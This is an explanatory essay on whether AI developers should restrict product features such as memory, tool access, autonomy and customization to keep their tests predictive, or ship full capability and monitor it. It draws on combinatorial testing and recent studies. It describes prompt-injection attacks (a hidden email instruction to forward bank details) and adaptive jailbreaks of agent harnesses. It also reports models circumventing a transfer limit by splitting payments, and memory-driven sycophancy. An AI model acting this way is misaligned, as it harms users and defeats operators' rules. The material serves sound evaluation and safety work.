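# Restricting AI product features to keep them testable, or shipping full capability and monitoring it

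## What does a developer trade when it holds back a feature?

Companies that build AI assistants decide at every release which features to include. An assistant is more useful if it can keep notes on its users, read their email, work for an hour without supervision, or take on a personality that a customer writes for it. But these features can also put it in conditions the developer did not test. Some developers omit or limit them so that their test results still apply to the product people use, which means giving up some usefulness and whatever they would have learned from real use. Others release the fuller product and watch for what the tests missed, but they are less able to predict how it will behave.

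### The model and the product

A language model consists of parameters, a very large set of numbers that engineers set by training on large amounts of text, and an architecture that uses them to turn an input into an output. People rarely use a model on its own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent line between an AI model and an AI system. They proposed defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus an interface and any further components. By that definition, the system includes the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation (the system prompt) and any database the model can search, since neither consists of trained parameters.

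"Product" here means roughly what Sun and colleagues call a "system": the model plus its instructions, memory, tools, interface and safeguards. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This distinction can matter in court. In a Chinese case over the chat application AlienChat, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the judges held the application's developer at fault for obscene output because they found that the components around the model had elicited it.

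A feature is any part of the product that changes what the model sees or can do, and a configuration is a combination of feature settings. A test result applies to a configuration because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software are part of what a test measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the company's tests of ChatGPT agent, a product launched in July 2025 that browses websites, runs code and completes tasks for a user. For a comparison on factual questions, OpenAI also let an older model, o3, browse the web, and o3 did better than in the results OpenAI had published earlier for it without browsing.

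### What each feature adds

Suppose a freelance designer asks a question-answering assistant how to press a client politely for an overdue payment. The model receives the system prompt and the designer's message, and it can do nothing but return text, so poor advice does harm only if the designer follows it.

When the developer adds **memory**, the model receives the same question along with notes from earlier conversations, for example that the client is an old friend and that the last reminder sounded too soft. Two people who type identical words no longer give the model identical input. ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved details, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that also draws on the user's chat history. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but OpenAI says that details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember. The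 model's input can therefore change from one week to the next even if the user hasn't changed any settings.

Email access is a form of **tool access**, the ability to use other software. The assistant can search the designer's inbox, read the exchange with the client and draft a reply, which the designer then sends. Its input now includes text that neither the designer nor the developer wrote, because anyone who knows the designer's address can send an email that the model may read. The model's own actions, such as its searches, also affect what it reads. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a language model with retrieval, tools and memory as the basic building block of such products, and says current models write their own search queries and select their own tools.

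**Autonomy** is the extent to which the product acts without a person's approval. The designer tells the assistant to chase overdue invoices every Friday, and it reads, writes and sends emails, then reads the replies and sends more. It uses nearly the same tools as before, but nobody looks at a draft before it goes out. A mistaken first email shapes the client's reply, which becomes input to the next step. Autonomy comes in degrees. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Willison quotes Anthropic on agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or stop after a maximum number of steps.

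The last of the four features is **customization**, which lets users or business customers write part of the assistant's instructions. The designer might tell the assistant to always be curt. An accounting firm that builds its own service on the same model might write a whole character for the assistant, with rules that the developer's testers never read.

### Tests, monitoring and the machinery of release

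Pre-deployment evaluation means the tests that a developer, or someone it invites, runs before users get the product. They include fixed sets of questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which people attack the product to find its weaknesses. Testers can examine the model alone or the whole product. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole system, including its tools, but cautions that testing a system that can search the internet for historical events gives no evidence of what the model itself has retained about them. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT agent, which could look up answers to tests meant to measure its reasoning.

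Post-deployment monitoring means watching real use after release to find and correct failures. Bengio and colleagues also include collecting user feedback and making the improvements that follow. One reason to monitor is that some changes happen only after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the data a system receives, changes in users' behaviour in response to its outputs, and unintended uses, and gives Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as the example.

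A feature gate is a common software tool that sits between testing and monitoring. It lets a developer turn a feature on or off for chosen users without releasing new software. A gate makes it possible, for example, to limit a feature to paying users, as when ChatGPT gained its memory of past chats and, Search Engine Journal reported, only Plus and Pro subscribers had it at first. Users may also have their own switches. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a temporary chat that runs without memory, so one person can use the same product in two configurations.

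In a staged rollout, a developer releases a version to successively larger groups and checks it before each expansion. It might give the email assistant to its own staff, then to one user in a hundred, then to everyone. Rollback means returning users to the earlier version after a problem is found, but it does not recall emails the assistant has already sent.

### What "testable" means

Here, a product is "testable" if its pre-release test results give a usable estimate of how it will behave in real use, whether or not that behavior is safe. For example, if an assistant emails the wrong person in about 2 of every 100 runs both in testing and after release (the figures are invented), it is testable on this point, though many developers would refuse to ship it. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 in tests but 1 in 50 in real use, the product is not testable, even though its test results looked far better.

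Testability also comes in degrees, and it depends on the behaviour and the configuration. The assistant may be testable for rude language but not for misdirected email, or testable only while memory is off. How accurate an estimate must be depends on the decision. A developer can accept a rougher figure for an assistant that drafts birthday greetings than for one that pays invoices.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) puts the idea into practice. The developer predicts rates of misbehaviour before release and later compares them with what users encounter, so the evaluation becomes a forecast that can prove wrong. Many evaluations would do badly by this standard. Bengio and colleagues write that results from before deployment often fail to predict behaviour in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

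A developer can use a test score to estimate how often a problem will occur in real use if it knows how to convert one into the other. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI attempts this for a test of whether the agent's answers show harmful gender stereotypes when the user's name suggests a man or a woman. OpenAI considers the test prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use, which is accurate only if the factor of ten is right.

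Other figures in the card can't be converted this way. In one set of attacks, based on scenarios that red-teamers had found, a web page was designed to make the agent fetch private data and give it away. The agent resisted in 67% of cases. OpenAI notes that this figure is for the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmation requests that surround it in the product. Testers also selected these attacks for a challenge set, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed.

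### Three reasons for holding a feature back

A developer may hold back a feature to keep its assistant testable, because it can estimate how the assistant behaves without the feature but not yet with it.

A developer may instead hold back a feature for fear of misuse. Some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands however well the developer understands them. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned about malicious applications. When misuse is the concern, an accurate test of a capability can be the reason the developer withholds it.

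The feature may also open a path for attackers, whatever the user's intentions. The usual worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a stranger could send the designer an email with a hidden instruction to forward the designer's bank details. An assistant without email access would never read it. One that can only draft replies might obey it, but the designer would have a chance to notice. One with permission to act alone could send the details before anyone looked.

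Asking what would justify lifting the restriction helps separate these reasons. If the concern is testability, better tests would be enough. If it is misuse, the developer needs stronger safeguards or a way to vet users. If it is attacks, the developer needs a defence that holds up, or a version of the feature that gives attackers fewer ways in.

In actual products the reasons overlap. ChatGPT agent launched with a number of restrictions, and OpenAI stated which risks they were to address.

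| Restriction at launch | Feature limited | Risk that OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off | Memory | Prompt injection |
| Terminal network requests limited mainly to downloading images and certain datasets | Tool access | Prompt injection |
| Certain websites blocked | Tool access | Harmful or disallowed tasks |
| User must confirm actions such as purchases and emails | Autonomy | Prompt injection; the agent's own mistakes |
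| "Watch Mode": in sensitive settings such as a bank account, the agent pauses when the user leaves or goes inactive | Autonomy | Prompt injection; mistakes; harmful or disallowed tasks |

OpenAI switched memory off so that an injected instruction could not extract what was stored there. This also made testing simpler, whether or not the company intended it, because testers did not have to guess what notes each user's account would contain. Similarly, the agent launched without custom developer messages (instructions from businesses that build on a model), so OpenAI tested conflicts between its own instructions and the user's without having to account for a third set.

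Inconclusive tests can also lead a developer to add restrictions against misuse. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution.

### Two strategies and the ground between them

A developer that prioritizes testability ships only the configurations its tests cover. It keeps memory off, lets tools read but not write, and requires a person to approve every consequential step. It may also end conversations after a fixed number of turns, a limit Microsoft imposed on Bing Chat in February 2023. The developer adds a feature once it has a test whose results it trusts. Until then, users go without the feature, and the developer can't observe how they would use it.

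A developer that ships full capability and monitors it expects its most informative measurements to come after release. It still tests beforehand, but it does not withhold a feature because the tests are incomplete. After release, it gathers complaints and usage figures and looks for failures, then changes the instructions, retrains the model or rolls the product back. OpenAI's principle of "iterative deployment", learning about safety from the use of each successive system, leans toward this approach. Users get memory, tools and autonomy from the first day, but they are also the first to encounter any problems the tests missed.

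Mixed strategies vary who gets a feature, how much of it they get, and when. A developer can give the full product to a small group and a reduced one to everyone else, or give everyone email access but require approval for payments and not for searches. For future models whose risks might outweigh their benefits, OpenAI mentions using constrained environments, limiting access to trusted users, and releasing tools or technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Restrictions can also be provisional. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the memory setting, Watch Mode and the terminal limits, and that its decision on Watch Mode would depend on progress on other safeguards and what it learned from deployment.

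## Why does each added feature make a product harder to test?

Developers leave out features to keep a product testable partly because each feature that users can switch on or off doubles the number of configurations. A few new features can therefore create more configurations than a developer can test. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed and found a good way around it. Their method helps less with AI products, and it helps least with memory, customization and long sessions, where the variation is in text or history.

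### Counting configurations

If the freelance designer's assistant has a single switch, for memory, it has two configurations. Adding a switch for web search makes four, because either memory setting can go with either search setting, and a third switch makes eight. Ten switches give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. If the developer removes two of them, 2⁸ = 256 configurations remain, so removing a fifth of the features eliminates three-quarters of the configurations.

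A setting with more than two values increases the number of combinations to test by more than an on/off setting does. If the designer can choose to approve every email, only those that mention money, or none, that setting triples the number of combinations.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate its own work). Liu says that testing 32 combinations takes substantial computation and that each further component doubles the amount.

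### Covering every pair

Software engineers address this problem with combinatorial testing, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) set out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The method relies on the observation that most software failures come from one setting or from a few acting together. In one of their examples, a program reaches a faulty line only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so a tester who varies one quantity at a time from normal values may never reach it. In a NASA database application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two values together triggered 93%. None of the failures in the systems that NIST studied needed a combination of more than six values.

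A tester can therefore aim to cover every pair of settings instead of every configuration. Ten switches form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 states to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few well-chosen tests are enough. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the minimum number of tests, which is six for ten on/off settings. The paper's construction produces the following set, where a dash means off.

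| Setting | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| Web search | – | on | on | – | on | – |
| Calendar | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| File upload | – | on | – | on | on | – |
| Running code | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| Inbox access | – | on | – | – | on | on |
| Sending without approval | – | – | on | on | on | – |
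| Voice | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| Payments | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| Custom instructions | – | – | – | on | on | on |

Test 1 covers "both off" for every pair. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings share the same three. Any two groups of three chosen from five overlap, so the two settings in every pair are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each setting in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. Five tests are not enough, because by the same formula they can cover at most four settings.

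Covering larger combinations takes more tests. For ten on/off switches, Lawrence and colleagues list 12 tests to cover every combination of three settings and 24 to cover every combination of four. For combinations of six, they put the minimum between 96 and 116, still about a tenth of the 1,024 possible configurations. The extra tests can be worth running because pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs, according to Kuhn and colleagues.

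### Why language models shrink the saving

The six-test plan assumes that one test of a faulty combination will reveal the fault, but language models often vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, a total of 60,000 attempts. Under identical settings, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all of five attempts. The best-performing agent was steadier, at 63.5% and 49.1%, so more capable models may need fewer repeated tests, though still some.

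Suppose memory and inbox access together make the assistant email the wrong person in one run out of 20. A single test of the pair would miss this fault 95% of the time. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Repeating each of the six tests 59 times takes 354 runs for one task.

Smaller improvements take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues showed it takes about nine runs of the 500 tasks to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect an improvement of one. If the same figures held for the assistant, testing six configurations at 36 runs each would take 108,000 task attempts.

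A failure can also depend on more than two conditions. For example, the assistant might misdirect an email only when it has a note about an old friend, finds two people with that friend's name in the inbox, and can send without approval. In the table above, test 2 combines memory with inbox access, tests 3 and 4 combine memory with unapproved sending, and test 5 combines inbox access with unapproved sending. No test has all three on, so repeating those six configurations would never reveal the fault.

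Liu's experiment shows that components of an agent interact. On questions that require several facts, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but raised that of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A developer that replaces its model therefore can't assume that earlier findings about a pair of features still hold. However, the result for the larger model comes from one run of 100 questions, and Liu found almost no difference between configurations on Claude Haiku 4.5. Interactions between changes have also contributed to failures in released products, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

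Testers also have to recognise failures. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and note that a thousand tests are of little use if nobody can determine the right output for each. A crash is easy to spot, but a reminder to a client can be right in many wordings and wrong in subtle ways, so a person or another model has to judge it. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses a model as judge, and its developers checked that judge against 1,000 existing question-answer pairs. The judge's errors add to the variation between runs.

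### Settings that nobody can list

In the table, memory is a switch with two positions. In use, "on" stands for whatever notes the assistant holds about the person typing.

Memory is hard to test mainly because it is stored as free text, which comes with no list of variables and the values each can take. The number of possible memories is a smaller problem. If memory held only 30 yes/no facts about each user, it would have more than a billion possible states, yet by Lawrence and colleagues' formula, eight tests would cover every pair of facts. But that method requires a list of variables and values. Kuhn and colleagues note that testers must reduce a continuous quantity to a few values. That works for pressure if the program treats everything below 10 alike, since one value on each side of the threshold is enough. Nobody knows where the thresholds lie between "the client is an old friend"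 and "the client is an old friend who hates reminders". Testers can sort notes into categories such as family, health and money, but the model may not treat two notes in one category alike. Even when testers have a list, there can be too many combinations to test. *STELLAR* describes test inputs by a set of features, and covering every combination of them proved infeasible.

Customization also makes a product harder to test, because customers often write their own instructions for the assistant after release. An accounting firm may give its assistant a persona with rules that conflict with the developer's instructions. The developer can test a sample of such personas, but the firm can write a new one afterward.

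The order of events in a long session also matters. Ten different requests can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and an early one may change how the assistant handles a later one. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker write in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* that finding a fault often depends on the specific order of inputs leading up to it. They concede that combinatorial testing has deficiencies for systems whose response depends on their current state as well as the latest input. NIST's example is a credit card system, in which each transaction changes the balance for the next. An assistant's state includes every earlier message and reply, and because its replies vary, two sessions that begin identically can soon differ. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

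Some failures occur only in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session outgrows that limit, the product may replace earlier parts with a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe how summarizing can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", so the agent continues its task without that constraint. A tester who runs only short sessions will miss this failure because those sessions never trigger the summary.

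Agents add another difficulty because they change the environment they work in. Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an agent alters files, databases or web services, and those changes influence its later reasoning. Before release, the tester of the designer's assistant has to simulate the client who answers its emails, so the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) finds that traditional methods that alter a system's inputs to see whether it still behaves correctly are limited for multi-turn conversations, changing state and calls to external tools, and do little to model the memory that goes into a prompt.

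### How much a clean test result rules out

Developers can't list all these states, so they sample them by running many conversations and counting the failures. If they find none, they still need to know how high the true failure rate could be.

Let *p* be the true share of conversations in which the assistant fails. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make that outcome unlikely. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set the probability at 5%:

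(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent and representative tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good for more than about 30 tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that.

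If a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its product's failure rate is 3 in 10,000 conversations. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, as many as 30,000 could fail daily and still be consistent with the test results. The developer would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower that bound to 100 a day.

Those 10,000 tests also have to cover every configuration. If they are spread evenly over 1,024 configurations, each gets about ten, and ten tests without a failure put an upper bound of roughly 26% on that configuration's failure rate (an exact calculation, since ten is too few for the shortcut). Removing two switches leaves 256 configurations with about 39 tests each, which lowers the bound to between 7% and 8%. With the same number of tests, the developer of the restricted product learns much more about how it will behave for each user.

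The developer can pool the results and keep the overall bound of 3 in 10,000, but the average failure rate can be low even when one configuration fails often. Suppose one configuration accounts for 1 in 5,000 conversations and fails every time. Ten thousand representative tests would have about a 14% chance of never including it, and at 100 million conversations a day it would cause 20,000 failures daily.

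The rule also requires independent tests. A developer that runs 1,000 prompts ten times each has 10,000 results but only 1,000 different situations. Repeated runs help measure how much the model varies on each prompt, but provide little information about prompts nobody wrote. If failures depend almost entirely on the prompt, the effective number of tests is closer to 1,000, and the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 conversations a day.

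Tests that do not resemble real use are a worse problem, because running more of them does not help. Suppose every test starts with an empty memory, but 5% of real conversations draw on months of notes, and the assistant fails in 1 in 100 of those. The overall failure rate is at least 5 in 10,000, or 50,000 conversations a day, which is above the supposed upper bound of 30,000. If the developer ran a million more tests with empty memory, its calculated bound would fall to about 3 in a million, but the true rate would stay the same. The bound applies only to the kind of conversation that the developer tested. Deliberately difficult tests, such as OpenAI's stereotype prompts for ChatGPT agent, instead overestimate the failure rate in real use.

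A sample that is representative at launch may not stay representative. Kuhn and colleagues observe that when use of an application jumps, components that have run for months without trouble can start producing errors, because new customers enter combinations of values that had not occurred before. A developer that tests an assistant on how its first users use it faces the same risk when different people start using it.

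### Testing only the common and the dangerous

A developer can argue that it only needs to test the configurations most people use and those that could do serious harm. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* similarly argues that testers of ordinary software need only cover the combinations of factors that trigger faults. Testers don't know in advance which combinations those are, so NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors.

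For common configurations, the reply is persuasive. If 20 configurations account for 95% of conversations (an invented figure), the developer can run 500 of its 10,000 tests on each, and finding no failures would put an upper bound of 0.6% on each one's failure rate. The developer may also be able to infer something about the configurations it skips. *Pimp My LLM* (2026), which studies the technical settings that control how a model generates text, samples a small subset of an exponentially large space and cites earlier work in which such samples supported accurate predictions. In Liu's experiment on the small Llama model, adding up the separate effects of the five components explained about 92% of the variation in average scores across the 32 combinations. If a product behaves this way, its developer can learn most of what it needs about average performance by testing features one at a time.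 Average performance is a poor guide to rare failures, though, because a combination with an ordinary average score can still send someone's bank details to a stranger once in several thousand runs.

Dangerous cases are easier to list than they might seem, because an assistant can move money, delete files or send messages only through tools that the developer has given it, and there are far fewer tools than conversations. Testers can start with each harmful action and work backwards to the situations that might lead to it. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), larger sets of tests exposed a broader range of unsafe patterns in how agents use tools, although the gains diminished and complete coverage remained out of reach.

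Testing the common and the dangerous configurations is enough when failures in the remaining conversations are minor, reversible or blocked by a safeguard outside the model. In the example, the other 5% come to 5 million conversations a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among them would mean 5,000 failures a day. A developer can accept that if the failure is an awkward phrase, but not if it is an unauthorised payment, unless a safeguard such as a confirmation step blocks the payment in every configuration.

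The approach also requires the developer to know which configurations are common and to recognise the dangerous ones. A long session that loses its instruction to ask before acting may look harmless on a list of settings. Before a feature has users, the developer can borrow usage data from a similar product. But for a new kind of memory or a new degree of autonomy, the best evidence comes from releasing the feature, at least to a few people.

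## How much does behaviour change when memory, tools or long sessions are added?

Testers need to check each configuration separately only if the product behaves differently in them, for example if the designer's assistant answers differently when memory is on. Researchers can measure the difference by sending the same requests to a model with and without one feature. The results vary widely with the model and the design of the feature. When one study added the software that lets models use tools, the effect ranged from a fall of 20 percentage points in harmful answers to a rise of 70.

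### Memory

Several studies of memory measure sycophancy, which is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American colleges spent two weeks sending their usual AI assistant queries to the study's chatbot, which was built on GPT 4.1 Mini. They averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

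Each model answered without context, then with a student's conversation history, and then with a memory profile that summarised the student based on that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
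| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. A developer that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory would have badly underestimated how often it sided with a user who had a profile. Testing GPT 5.1 without memory would have had little effect on the estimate, at least on these ten conflicts.

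A short profile had more effect than the full history on three of the models, but the researchers supplied the profile together with a prompt to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results are consistent with this. Sycophancy did not depend significantly on how well a model understood the student's personality, and it rose in some models even when the added conversations contained nothing about the student, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining a profile with a prompt is realistic, because a developer that ships memory also has to decide what to tell the model about using it, but the profile alone may not account for the 45 points.

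The researchers built profiles with a simple method because companies do not offer their own memory features through the API that researchers use. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with some long contexts, a failure that a short test would never have shown, and the researchers had to discard 38% of the students' histories for that model.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated some of the causes that Jain and colleagues had combined. The researchers, who work at Meta, gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to draw agreement, each in the voice of an invented user. They counted agreement as a failure only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Some runs had no added context, while others included a one-paragraph profile of that user, a profile of a different user, or a conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces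 of words).

A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so length alone does not explain the rise. This drop seems to conflict with the increases Jain and colleagues found after adding unrelated conversations, but it is an average over 14 models, and a few of them may have reacted differently.

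All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing the long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the effect from 6.97 points to 3.87.

These increases are much smaller than most of those in the student study, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In every conflict Jain and colleagues used, the user was wrong, and the profiles they supplied came with the prompt to personalize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their result as a stress test with synthetic users, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants agree when they shouldn't. OpenAI has reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o, so the effect is not confined to experiments.

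The design of the memory system also affects behaviour. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and found more sycophancy with the memory systems, largely because of the step that extracts what to remember. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, was more accurate on average with a memory system called A-Mem than with the full dialogue. But sycophancy rose from about 25% to 35% in one group of tests, and the use of outdated memories rose from 56% to 65% in another, which a developer measuring only average accuracy would have missed.

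*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between remembering well and using memories well. It tested for "over-personalization", which includes irrelevant references to the user, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Four memory systems lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same models without memory. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because a model without memories can't bring them up at the wrong moment. But a model without memories can still accept a user's factual mistakes, and adding memory made this problem worse too. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting such mistakes without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. With the same model, MEMOS scored best of the memory systems on a separate recall test but did worse on over-personalization than simple retrieval of past messages.

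Users do not always prefer answers that draw on memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer written with access to personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%. They favoured the answers with memory for GPT and Claude, but those without it for Gemini. Telling the models to personalize conservatively raised the preference for memory to 43.3%, and telling them to do so aggressively lowered it to 34.6%. A setting labelled "memory" therefore gives users little idea of what they will get, since a one-sentence instruction changes it.

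### Tools

The usual concern with tools is whether a model that refuses a request in conversation will also refuse to carry it out. Yu, Carroll and Bentley studied this in a simulated bank in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They told two models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split larger payments to get round the limit. In a third of the 1,500 runs, the model could only write text. In the rest, it also had a transfer tool, and the bank either let forbidden transfers through or blocked them.

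In one example, the model was asked to transfer $2,000, described as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused and cited the limit. With tools, it sent two payments of $1,000 when the bank allowed them, and tried to send the full amount when transfers were blocked.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | – |
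| Ambiguous, such as an "internal adjustment" | 85% | 76% | – |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The percentages with tools measure attempted or completed forbidden transfers. The text-only column measures answers that broke the policy in words, and a dash in that column means Yu and colleagues report no figure.

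The results with and without the transfer tool are hard to compare directly, because a model without the tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. Its rate was zero by design, and it could break the policy only in its advice. Llama's advice never did, but Mistral's sometimes did, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly in text. In emergencies, Mistral broke the policy as often in its advice as it did through the tool.

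Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%, and they attribute the difference to the bank's controls. That explanation does not fit their design, because the 41% comes from the setting where the bank allowed such transfers. Both models are also small or old by the standards of 2026, and all the requests concern one kind of transaction. The experiment does show that a model's correct refusal in text can be a poor predictor of what it does with a tool.

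A fairer comparison tests for a failure that can also happen without tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) measured how often models that accept images as well as text failed to refuse harmful requests, with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for models with public parameters and from 22.1% to 26.3% for commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. These increases are far smaller than those in the simulated bank, but they appeared in every model and on every set of requests in the main experiment.

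*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looked for the cause of such changes by adding the usual parts of an agent's input one by one and measuring how well an internal signal in the model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The descriptions of the available tools weakened the signal most. Harmless text of about the same length weakened it less. The study measured the model's internal state, not its behaviour, but if the result carries over, giving a model a tool can change how it handles a request even before it uses the tool.

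*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar weakening in four of five models when they chose an action. Up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Restoring the weakened signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something else must contribute.

Training may close part of this gap. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a small amount of further training on written refusals sometimes also reduced harmful tool calls, while leaving nearly all harmless calls intact. The same training failed on other models, two of which stopped using tools for harmless requests.

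### Instructions and the software around the model

To use tools, a model needs additional software, often called a harness, that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models alone and inside five published harnesses for scientific work. They counted how often the models complied with 50 harmful chemistry requests.

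For direct requests, the effect of adding a harness ranged from a 2-point fall in the compliance rate to a 70-point rise. The largest rise came from one harness with GPT-5.2. With the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, no harness raised the rate, and the largest change was a fall of 2 points, or one request out of 50.

Lee and colleagues then used an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrites each request in response to the model's earlier answers, and found that the newest model's refusals were less reliable inside an agent. The attack succeeded with 2% of the requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and with 8% to 30% against the same model in the five harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The older GPT-5.2 was already vulnerable on its own, at 56%, and the harnesses raised or lowered that rate by up to 20 points. The researchers ran this attack only once because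 of its cost, and they do not know which part of a harness causes the change.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much a few sentences of customization can change a model's behaviour. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law office, and asked for things that privacy rules forbid. One version of the instructions was neutral, another told the model to check that each action was authorized, and a third told it to call tools proactively and gather as much as possible. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied between versions by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

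Some of that range reflects the assistant simply following instructions. In most of the settings, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, so the third version came close to an instruction to commit a violation. But a business might well write something like it to make its assistant more thorough. If the accounting firm from the earlier example did so, the developer's tests under neutral instructions could be wrong by tens of points.

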